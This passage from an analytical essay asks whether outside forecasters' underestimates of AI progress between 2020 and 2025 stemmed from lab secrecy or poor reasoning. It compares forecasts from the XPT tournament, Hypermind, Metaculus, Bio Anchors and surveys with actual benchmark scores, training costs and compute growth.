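| 2022 | OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge models trained on images as well as text | Partly right. OpenAI had one but kept it private until March 2023; PaLM and ChatGPT handled only text |
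| 2023 | The largest models have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars | Google reached that size in 2022. Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, but OpenAI did not give its size |
| 2024 | No run is substantially larger, and the biggest uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Plausible. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1, but several rivals disclosed nothing |
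| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts | Too late by about three years. Meta's Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022 |

Kokotajlo was unusually optimistic about AI progress, but he still underpredicted it for Diplomacy. He expected developers to need a giant general-purpose model to play the game, but Meta used a much smaller language model and a separate planning system.

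His story is difficult to score as a whole because he did not give each event a probability. His correct predictions are also not independent, since anyone who assumes that models will keep improving with scale, and that companies will sell them, would also predict chatbots, rising costs and a rush of investment. Still, the assumption was right, and he wrote it down more than a year before ChatGPT.

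Kokotajlo later recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him the story seemed about right. They evidently found it less surprising than most readers did. These contacts make him an imperfect example of an outsider, since someone with friends at the labs can learn which public ideas people there take seriously without hearing any secrets.

### How many readers drew the opposite conclusion?

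Branwen and Kokotajlo are well known partly because they were right. If enough people read the same papers and publish different forecasts, some forecasts will be accurate even if the papers are a poor guide. Branwen and Kokotajlo's success shows that outsiders could reach roughly the right conclusion from public information, but not that a competent reader should have reached it.

Branwen himself gives reasons to doubt that it was easy. Although he wrote that the previous decade's AI progress had been easy to predict for anyone who had listened to the right people, GPT-3 surprised even him. In the same essay, he asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of."

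Some experts drew the opposite conclusion, though nobody seems to have counted how many readers did. In spring 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues considered two recent models, one of which was about twice as large as the other but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA. According to Brown and colleagues, Bisk's group argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

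The same figures could support a different forecast. The larger model had 17 billion parameters and scored 68%. GPT-3 is a little over three doublings larger, so at 1.5 points per doubling it should have scored about 73%. It scored 76% without solved examples and 86% with them. The trend that Bisk and colleagues found disappointing therefore matched the first score fairly well, though it would not have predicted the second. They could have made this calculation without inside information from OpenAI. Their main argument, however, was that machines cannot learn the full meaning of language from text alone, and a higher LAMBADA score does not refute that.

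Branwen thought such doubts were common and complained of the disdain for scaling among researchers on Twitter. But he was arguing against these people, and the loudest critics online may not have been typical. The labs' behaviour is better evidence, but a company that expected a larger model to work might still have declined to build it because of the cost.

A fair test would need forecasts from a large group of people who had access to the papers. The forecasts would have to be recorded before anyone knew the answers, and the wrong ones kept along with the right ones. Forecasting contests come closer to this than a search for essays that turned out to be right.

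## What did outsiders predict in 2022, while OpenAI was finishing GPT-4?

The XPT was a forecasting contest that ran in 2022, while OpenAI was finishing GPT-4. Its organisers recorded every forecast and later published both the correct and incorrect ones. AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers that summer.

| Date | At OpenAI | Among outside forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | GPT-4 has not finished training | The XPT begins, and AI Impacts opens its survey on 12 June |
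| August 2022 | Training ends, and outside experts begin testing the model | AI Impacts closes its survey on 3 August |
| 31 October 2022 | Testing continues | XPT participants make their last revisions |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which runs on an older model | |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 and publishes its test scores | |

When AI Impacts stopped collecting answers, GPT-4 was still in training or had just finished. OpenAI could have told the respondents how large the run was and what error it expected, but it had few test results. The XPT's participants could revise their forecasts until the end of October, two to three months after GPT-4 finished training. By then, anyone with access to the model could have run a benchmark on it and used the score in a forecast.

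### How the tournament worked

The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate change or existential risk in general. There were 172 questions, many with answers due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. When the answer was a quantity, participants gave five figures, from a 5th percentile to a 95th. The 95th percentile is the figure that the forecaster thinks has a 5% chance of being too low.

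Participants worked in teams, argued in writing, and summarised each team's arguments in a document called a rationale. Many of the questions will not have answers for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute could not immediately reward accuracy on those. It instead paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive rationales and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast. Few participants changed their minds despite these bonuses.

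The discussion was often thin. One participant recalled, in a comment on the institute's announcement, that feedback on his notes usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then he had forgotten the details. He also thought most people had rushed their own notes. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Few of those who remained answered the technical questions about AI. The questions on computing costs were each answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts, of whom only five or six specialised in AI.

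About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about advanced AI, so the experts may have expected faster progress in AI before they read the questions. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years, so even the 2024 questions were slightly beyond their usual range.

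### The largest training run

For one XPT question, participants forecast how much anyone would spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The answer depended directly on a lab's private budget. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Rose Hadshar reports a median forecast for 2024 of $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among all experts.

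By August 2022, OpenAI may already have spent more on training GPT-4 than the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI guessed that the training cost $43 million, and Hadshar also uses a figure of $50 million. If either is right, the forecast was 19–30% below what OpenAI had already spent. Sam Altman's figure of more than $100 million would make the gap much larger, but he did not explain what it included, and the XPT question covered only compute, not salaries or data. Epoch's figures match the question more closely, but they are guesses because OpenAI has published no figures.

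The forecasts for later years look worse. Hadshar calculates in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters expected spending on the largest run to double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Starting from $35 million, that rate gives about $300 million in 2050. Participants who argued for low spending put it below $110 million in 2030 and at no more than $200 million in 2050. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months for the largest AI models*, estimated a rate more than twelve times as fast. If that rate held after GPT-4, spending on the largest run would have passed the superforecasters' 2050 figure by mid-2024.

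The experts' median forecast started well above the superforecasters' and became less accurate as it fell during the discussion. The superforecasters' forecasts rose only a little. The experts learned nothing new about OpenAI during that time, so any who changed their minds did so because of other participants' arguments. But so many experts dropped out that the median might have fallen only because those with the highest forecasts left.

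### Why they expected so little spending

OpenAI's accounts would have undercut some of the forecasters' reasons. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Another cited DeepMind's Chinchilla results, published that spring, and argued that the world did not have enough text to properly train models much above 100 billion parameters. It concluded that GPT-4 "will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", which had 70 billion. A model that small is hard to reconcile with a bill of $43 million or more, since another team estimated that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had cost $4.6 million.

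The team that cited Chinchilla also mentioned cost-cutting at Meta and Google, and said that the days of easy money might be over. It could not have known about Microsoft's second investment in OpenAI, which was still secret. The cost-cutting was real, and Ajeya Cotra gave the same reason when she lowered her own spending forecast in 2022. Forecasters who had only public information therefore had some reason to expect restraint in spending.

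Other arguments were weak regardless of what OpenAI was spending. One team extended the growth rate from OpenAI's 2018 post and calculated that the largest training run would cost $200 billion by 2023–24, more than any company could pay. It also noticed that GPT-3 had cost far less than the trend implied. Both observations were fair, but they did not support the team's prediction that costs in 2024 would be about the same as in 2022, because spending could still double each year even if it could not grow tenfold.

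Participants could also have allowed for unreleased models, which the question counted. Cotra had written in 2020 that the most expensive training run was probably unpublished, and perhaps two to eight times larger than the largest public one. Multiplying the superforecasters' median by that range gives $70–280 million. Hadshar found that the forecasters gave this possibility little weight, and she could not tell whether they disagreed with it, overlooked it or misunderstood the rules. The tournament's full report does list secret experiments among the arguments for *lower* spending, which makes sense only if a secret run would not count.

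The superforecasters' ranges were also narrow. Their median 95th percentile for 2024 was $70 million, so they were 95% confident that nobody would spend more than that on compute for a single run in the next two years, although they had no access to any lab's budget. The same calculation as before gives a 95th percentile of about $1 billion for 2050.

### How much would OpenAI's bill have helped?

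A rough calculation can separate the effect of not knowing GPT-4's cost from the effect of assuming slow growth. If GPT-4 cost $45 million and spending then doubled every eight months, the largest run would cost about $510 million by the end of 2024, 28 months later. That is about 11 times the starting cost, whereas the superforecasters' $35 million is 3.5 times the $10 million that one team took as the current cost.

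| What the forecaster knows or assumes | Forecast for the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Current cost of $10 million, growing 3.5-fold | $35 million |
| GPT-4's cost of $45 million, growing 3.5-fold | About $160 million |
| Current cost of $10 million, doubling every eight months | About $110 million |
| GPT-4's cost of $45 million, doubling every eight months | About $510 million |

On these assumptions, the starting cost and the growth rate account for similar shares of the error. The calculation is only illustrative, since the participants did not all start from $10 million, and Cottier and Rahman published their rate two years after the tournament. But a similar rate was public by 2020, when Cotra forecast that the largest run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Her forecast required spending to double about every six months, which she thought was in line with recent growth. At least one XPT team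 discussed it.

Over longer periods the growth rate matters far more than the starting point. Correcting the starting point would raise the superforecasters' implied figure for 2050 from $300 million to a little over $1.3 billion. Spending that doubled every two and a half years, as Cotra expected from 2025 onwards, would grow about 1,350-fold by 2050, compared with less than ninefold at the superforecasters' rate.

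Hadshar found much the same when she put the superforecasters' figures into Epoch's model of when AI would transform the economy. The model's median date moved from 2036 to 2065, mostly because the superforecasters expected slower growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency. Their estimate of current spending made very little difference. So the spending figure OpenAI was hiding mattered for forecasts of 2024 but had little effect on the superforecasters' longer forecasts.

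Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was 29 times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. She had more contact with OpenAI's researchers than most outsiders, but she defended her forecast with public facts, such as the cash that Google and Microsoft held. Her forecast may have been too high, but the gap between the two suggests that people working from the public record had to rely heavily on judgement.

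Participants also made mistakes when forecasting the lowest retail price of a fixed amount of computing power at the end of 2024, even though chip prices are public. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, and that most had therefore predicted prices higher than those already available. According to Hadshar, Epoch's estimate of the current price was already outside the superforecasters' 90% confidence interval by 2023.

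### The benchmark questions

The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of the capability questions. The last column below is a judgement about what someone with access to GPT-4 could have learned before the tournament closed.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Would GPT-4 have settled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | Nearly |
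| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | Probably, if someone ran the test |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | No |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | No |

MMLU is the clearest case of forecasters lacking information that a lab had. Shortly before the tournament closed, the best published score was about 75%, from a Google model. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to OpenAI's technical report, and the leading models of the next two years improved on that by only a few points. Someone who had seen GPT-4's score in October 2022 could have forecast those later results well by adding very little to it. They would also have had to guess that OpenAI would publish the score, but the company had published GPT-3's scores and had good reason to advertise better ones.

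QuALITY tests whether a model can answer multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. OpenAI did not include it in GPT-4's technical report, so its staff may never have run it. They could easily have done so, because GPT-4 could process a whole passage at once. A strong MMLU result would also have been a hint that GPT-4 would do well on QuALITY, since broad knowledge and careful reading help on both tests.

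On MATH, the most useful fact was already public. At the end of June 2022, when the tournament had just begun, Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific and mathematical text. It scored 50% when Google's researchers took its most common answer from many attempts at each problem. GPT-4 was not clearly better, scoring from the low 40s to the low 50s depending on how people prompted it. The much higher scores that followed came largely from training and prompting methods that researchers developed after the tournament. A participant with access to GPT-4 would have learned that a general-purpose model could roughly match a specialised one, but would still have had to predict most of the later improvement.

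Seeing inside OpenAI might have made the Olympiad forecasts worse. GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a far easier contest for American school pupils in which leaving every answer blank earns 37.5. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, after labs had learned to train models to reason at length. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, nearly two years after the XPT closed. Even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret for ten months, as Shlegeris believes, nobody could have tested it in October 2022. People at the labs may have had plans or hunches about this kind of training, but they had no result that would have settled the question.

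Missing information therefore explains the MMLU forecasts well, probably explains the QuALITY forecasts, and explains little about the other two. Judging by the superforecasters' 2.3% and the experts' 8.6%, both groups gave their lowest probability to the Olympiad result, and OpenAI's unpublished information would have helped them least with that forecast.

### How surprising was the whole set?

If the four questions were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, and the domain experts' about 1 in 500. But the questions were closely related, because one very capable model could raise several scores at once. The chance of all four results still cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% according to the superforecasters and 8.6% according to the domain experts. The superforecasters' miss was therefore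 serious, while a good forecaster could expect a miss like the domain experts' about one time in twelve.

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters. Neither group officially had access to GPT-4, so OpenAI's secrecy doesn't explain the difference. The experts may have read the public evidence better, or heard more gossip from friends at the labs. They may also have been more inclined to believe in rapid AI progress, which would have made these forecasts more accurate whatever their reasons.

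Results from other subjects fit that last possibility. The same people were too optimistic about green technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, in millions of tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

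The participants evidently did not underestimate technology in general, but on both climate questions the superforecasters expected less progress than the domain experts did, as they had with AI. Their caution made them more accurate than the experts about hydrogen and carbon capture, but less accurate about language models. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups. The superforecasters' underestimate of AI progress looks more like the result of a habit of expecting little change, which usually works, than a particular failure to understand AI.

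Most participants forecast less accurately than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but the institute did not find that it beat trend extrapolation. These results cover every subject in the tournament, so they don't show how well trend extrapolation would have done on the AI questions alone, but they suggest that participants gained little by departing from the trend.

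### Did researchers change their minds after GPT-4?

AI Impacts asked similar questions before and after GPT-4's release, so its surveys offer another way to look at the missing information. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by about 2060. XPT participants gave broadly similar forecasts on a related question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a 46% chance by 2050 from the five AI specialists who answered and 20.5% from superforecasters.

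When AI Impacts repeated its survey in autumn 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. It had barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in the year between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The essay *Language models surprised us* concludes that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people had not seen this progress coming.

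The researchers later revised their forecasts, but this is only weak evidence that they had lacked the facts. They would probably have revised in the same direction if their reasoning had been the problem. Someone who had read the scaling papers and wrongly expected the gains to stop would also have changed their mind on seeing GPT-4. Suppose the chance of a large revision is 90% if the researchers had lacked facts and 80% if they had reasoned badly. Anyone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing the revision, put the chance that they lacked facts at only about 53%.

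ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been able to pay to use close relatives of that model for months before ChatGPT's release. Researchers who changed their forecasts because of ChatGPT were therefore partly reacting to abilities they could already have tested. They could not have tested GPT-4 until March 2023, but the survey cannot separate the effects of the two releases, or of the public argument about AI risk that followed them.

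The size of the revision is also evidence that new facts alone don't explain it. If GPT-4 had arrived three years earlier than a researcher expected, and nothing else about their view had changed, their date for high-level machine intelligence should have moved by about three years. A shift of 13 years suggests that many respondents also changed their minds about how quickly AI would improve after that.

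The survey answers may not be precise enough to support that reasoning. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to take over every human occupation, which should happen at roughly the same time as high-level machine intelligence. The 2023 respondents gave full takeover a 50% chance only by 2116, nearly 70 years after their date for high-level machine intelligence. In 2022, the date was 2164. The 2023 survey also drew on researchers from more conferences, so some of the 13-year shift between the surveys may reflect who answered. Some may also be noise, since the answers are so sensitive to wording.

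## Did forecasters also miss when the relevant facts were public?

Some of the 2022 forecasts would have been better if OpenAI had published GPT-4's test scores. Forecasts of things no lab had yet achieved, or of quantities anyone could look up, help show how much secrecy mattered in general. If outsiders did just as badly on those, something besides secrecy also caused their errors.

### A contest in 2021

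In August 2021, ten months before the XPT began, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The contest closed at the end of September. Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

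| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. On MATH, the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the benchmark, thought that was surprisingly fast. Google's Minerva nearly reached 52% in the first year.

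The forecasts may not have been the best the participants could do. Each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool was split across four years and 60–70 people, so the average payout was about $20 per person per question. Hypermind also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought that without this limit there was a 40% chance his MMLU interval would have included the result, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

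Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They could make their distribution as wide as they liked, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the score would be above 50% by then. Steinhardt later said that the very good, AI-focused forecasters he had consulted as a check were also surprised, judging by predictions they had recorded in advance. He thought the Hypermind participants were either not very good at AI questions or not trying hard enough.

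### What Google knew before Minerva

Google owned both teams that beat the forecasts, Google Research and DeepMind, so its employees might have been able to make better forecasts in September 2021.

| Date | What was public | What only Google or DeepMind could know |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Best scores of 6.9% on MATH and just under 50% on MMLU | Possibly Gopher's MMLU score; any plans for PaLM |
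| December 2021 | Gopher, with 60% on MMLU | Work on Chinchilla and PaLM |
| Spring 2022 | Chinchilla, with 67.5% on MMLU, and PaLM | Whether anyone was training PaLM further on mathematics |
| 30 June 2022 | Minerva, with 50.3% on MATH | |

On MMLU, the labs may well have had an advantage. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher about two months after Hypermind's contest closed, and Gopher's score was above the forecast for the following June. DeepMind had assembled the model's training text in November 2020, so it may have had the finished model while Hypermind's participants were making their forecasts.

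But DeepMind reached this score with modestly more training compute than GPT-3 had used. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it used about 5 × 10²³ operations, or 1.6 times GPT-3's total. Chinchilla used about the same amount. An outsider who assumed that the next large model would use twice as much compute as GPT-3 would have allowed enough for both results, but would have missed DeepMind's improvements to the training text and, in Chinchilla's case, the better balance between model size and data.

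On MATH, Google's employees had much less of an advantage. Google built Minerva from PaLM, and neither model was finished in September 2021. Someone at Google might have known about plans to build PaLM, but could not have looked up a score. The contest closed six months before Google announced PaLM in April 2022.

The smaller Minerva models are even better evidence that hidden compute does not explain the miss. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, reports scores of 14.1% for the version with 8 billion parameters and 27.6% for the one with 62 billion. Both beat the forecast of 12.7%, and both were much smaller than GPT-3. Google trained them on more text than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so the difference in cost was smaller than the difference in size suggests, but a company that could afford GPT-3 could have afforded either.

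Part of the largest model's score came from having it attempt each problem 64 times and taking its most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually few ways to get it right, so the wrong answers tend to be scattered. Google researchers had published the method that March. In 2021, a forecaster would have had to guess that someone would train a large model on mathematics and that someone would find a better way of using its answers.

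The public evidence was also misleading. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that scores rose very slowly with model size and said that substantial progress would probably need new algorithms. This was partly right, since better methods produced much of the improvement, but anyone who took it as a reason to expect slow progress would have been badly wrong.

A forecaster in this position could reasonably have expected a low score, but should have been much less sure of it. Few people had tried to build a system for MATH, and scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise quickly. A commenter on Steinhardt's post gave the example of LAMBADA, on which the best score went from 7.3% to 49% within a year. He thought even a score of 80% on MATH deserved more than a 5% chance, though he admitted he was saying so with hindsight.

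The forecast also looks worse than it might have because Google happened to announce Minerva on the day the question resolved. If Google had waited until July, the official answer would have been around 7%, and a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The 38-point error is therefore not a precise measure of how badly the forecasters understood AI.

### The second year

The forecasts for June 2023 allow a more direct comparison, because three sets of outsiders made them in the summer of 2022 from much the same public information. The best actual scores were 69.6% on MATH, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4 itself. Steinhardt compared the forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

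He had recorded his own forecasts on 17 July 2022. The MATH result was at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so neither greatly surprised him. The Metaculus community's forecast on the same day was slightly better than his. OpenAI did not finish training GPT-4 until August, so nobody could have tested the final model by then.

Hypermind's participants forecast MATH well but MMLU badly, where the result was far outside their distribution. In July their median MMLU forecast for the following summer was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out that combining two public models, Minerva for science and mathematics and Chinchilla for other subjects, would already give 74.2%. He said publicly that the forecast seemed too low, and participants had until 14 August to revise it.

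This is a clear mistake, but it accounts for only 1.7 of the 14 points between Hypermind's median and GPT-4's score. Poor reasoning seems to have mattered more, since Steinhardt and Metaculus saw the same public results and allowed for a much larger improvement. They might have heard rumours about GPT-4, but the reasons Steinhardt published don't depend on any. He expected most of the gain on MMLU to come from larger models, as it did.

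Some participants may have stopped paying attention. A commenter on Steinhardt's post, who had taken part in both Hypermind and the XPT, asked whether the 2023 results included forecasts left unchanged from the year before. The commenter also guessed that Hypermind's charts drew uninformed participants towards the current score by displaying it. The commenter had skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

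Steinhardt's account of the MATH result shows how outsiders can allow for a model they know nothing about. He had listed the ways the score might improve and guessed how much each would add, for a total of about 14 points. The score actually rose by a little over 19, though he used 18 in his later breakdown. He attributed about 11 points to GPT-4 being larger, better proportioned and trained on more text, and 8 to OpenAI having trained it on its own correct worked solutions, then subtracted one because it had seen less mathematical text than Minerva. These are guesses, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size. But his forecast held up even if they are right and more than half the gain came from a training run that OpenAI kept secret.

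He had forgotten that larger models usually train on more text too, which no lab was hiding. He thought the extra text was worth about 2 points.

Two successful forecasts by one professor are a short track record. He also changed his mind about who forecasts well. In 2022 he suspected, based partly on hallway conversations, that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than Hypermind's participants. A year later he thought the XPT's AI experts had done better than its superforecasters, and suggested that people try harder when they have to write down a number and might win money. If so, researchers' casual opinions about scaling in 2020 and 2021 may be a poor guide to what they could have predicted.

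### Benchmarks too low, compute too high

Hypermind's participants seem to have expected compute to grow quickly. The contest included two questions about it, and Lifland wrote at the time that the crowd was more confident than he was that compute would keep growing at close to the rate in OpenAI's 2018 post, roughly tenfold a year. Compute actually grew more slowly than that. If participants expected too much compute, hidden budgets don't easily explain why they predicted scores that were too low.

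A larger tournament on Metaculus had a similar result. Open Philanthropy commissioned it in 2019, with 111 questions about outcomes between six months and more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked the combined forecasts for bias by finding where each answer fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly, with as many below the 20th percentile as above the 80th.

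Across all the questions, the forecasters' errors in different directions cancelled out. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both compute and the number of papers researchers would publish. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the value of technology companies, but by little enough that it could have been chance.

The forecasters therefore weren't cautious about everything, whereas the XPT's superforecasters seem to have been. They also weren't good at these questions in general. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, in which zero means a forecast did no better than treating every possible answer as equally likely. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts scored above zero, but the tournament's average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site.

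That last figure is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. A Metaculus employee pointed out that someone who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would beat a guess that treats every sum as equally likely on only two rolls out of three. Many of the AI questions also closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site, so the comparison with other questions may be unfair.

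If the forecasters underpredicted benchmarks because they expected too little compute, they should have underpredicted compute too. But the compute questions covered public measures, such as how many operations per second a dollar's worth of GPU could perform and the combined power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, rather than the labs' training runs. Most of those supercomputers run scientific simulations, and some have no GPUs.

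A lab's training compute depends on both its spending and the price of chips. Suppose forecasters expect chips to deliver twice as much compute per dollar and a lab's spending to double, so that its training compute grows fourfold. If compute per dollar rises by only 50% but spending grows eightfold, training compute grows twelvefold. The forecasters would have overestimated hardware progress and still underestimated the lab's compute by a factor of three. The Metaculus result therefore rules out unexpectedly cheap hardware as the cause of the benchmark errors, but it is weaker evidence about secret budgets.

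The sample is also small, with 69 questions split across four categories, leaving few in each. Most came due before ChatGPT or soon after GPT-4, so the tournament provides little evidence about later forecasts. An earlier set of 34 resolved Metaculus questions showed no bias in either direction, and another analysis, from July 2021, found weak evidence that the site's users had expected AI to progress faster than it did.

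### A model that got spending right

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecasting model, Bio Anchors, is useful here because she had to state how fast she thought spending would grow. The model estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and when a lab could afford it. That date depended on spending, the price of compute, and algorithmic progress, meaning techniques that get the same result from fewer operations.

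Cotra assumed that spending on the largest run would double about every six months until 2025. Cottier and Rahman later estimated a somewhat slower rate, so she was not far off. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also concludes that she came close on spending and the price of compute. Its figures come from John Crox's 2025 review, which compared Epoch's data with her assumptions and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model.

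She was much further off on algorithmic progress. She assumed that a given amount of compute would go about 1.3 times as far each year, while Epoch estimates 3 times. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with how efficiently labs use it. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model had it growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold, about three times the model's figure. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 2.3, or roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Spending, chip prices and longer training runs together account for the remaining factor of about 1.3.

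This split is approximate. Astral Codex Ten also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in compute before any improvement in algorithms, so one of the two figures may be an error. Either way, it concludes that correcting only Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast very close to current ones.

Cotra had relied mainly on a public paper by two OpenAI researchers, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had halved every 16 months, so the same compute went about 1.7 times as far each year. She lowered this rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow one that many researchers were trying to improve. Her adjustment explains a little under a third of the error in her forecast of algorithmic progress. Most of the rest came from basing the forecast on AlexNet.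 Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 model had become easy.

She wrote at the time that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress. More work might have helped, but there was not much to find, and labs don't publish all their techniques. So secrecy could explain some of this error, though secret budgets explain little of it.

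It is also too early to say how wrong her final answer was. Her model put transformative AI in the 2050s, and it has not arrived, so only the growth rates have been tested. Crox found that Epoch's figures move the date in Davidson's version from 2043 to 2030, but that date is also a forecast.

### Most of the forecasts for 2025 were close

Outsiders have also made good forecasts while the labs were keeping more secrets than they had in 2021. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey around the end of 2024 that asked people to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. There were 421 respondents. Epoch AI reports their median forecasts:

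| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very difficult mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

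Where the table gives two scores, the second is from o3, which OpenAI announced while forecasters were still answering. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the miss on that benchmark is hard to interpret. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right.

The respondents didn't know how much compute the labs would use in 2025, but they could see how quickly scores had been rising and expect the rise to continue. Extrapolating this way may be easier over one year than over two or more. The respondents were also a more optimistic group than most, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, but their optimism doesn't seem to explain their accuracy. Those who expected this milestone after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately than those who expected it sooner, although the difference could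 easily be chance.

Cybench was the one large miss, and a few dozen respondents had explained their forecasts in writing. Some had not extended the existing trend, and said that the tasks were hard without explaining how they got from that to a number. Others had expected labs to keep high scores quiet to avoid scrutiny. This second mistake did involve missing information, because people inside the labs would have had a better idea of what their employers were willing to publish. But knowing how much compute the labs had would not have corrected it.

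FrontierMath is better evidence that secret results mattered. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10% above it afterwards. Later respondents may have differed from earlier ones, but the most obvious explanation is that the announcement removed most of the error and made people slightly too optimistic.

A missing fact made less difference to the revenue forecasts. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on an old number for OpenAI, when the up-to-date total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, more than $11 billion short.

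## What did people inside the labs predict before 2021?

Outsiders underestimated benchmark scores even when much of the relevant evidence was public. OpenAI's leaders had the same evidence and also knew their own plans, so if missing facts were the main problem, their forecasts should have been much better. The emails OpenAI published in 2024 contain 14 predictions definite enough to check. One was right, another was arguably right, and the other 12 were too optimistic.

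The table shows these predictions at face value, but nobody wrote the emails to be scored. Sutskever, who made most of the predictions, was asking Musk for more hardware. Musk had told him in 2016 that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months to impress talented recruits. Altman's predictions come from his December 2018 update to Musk, where he described the ones about language as a hope.

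| Prediction | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
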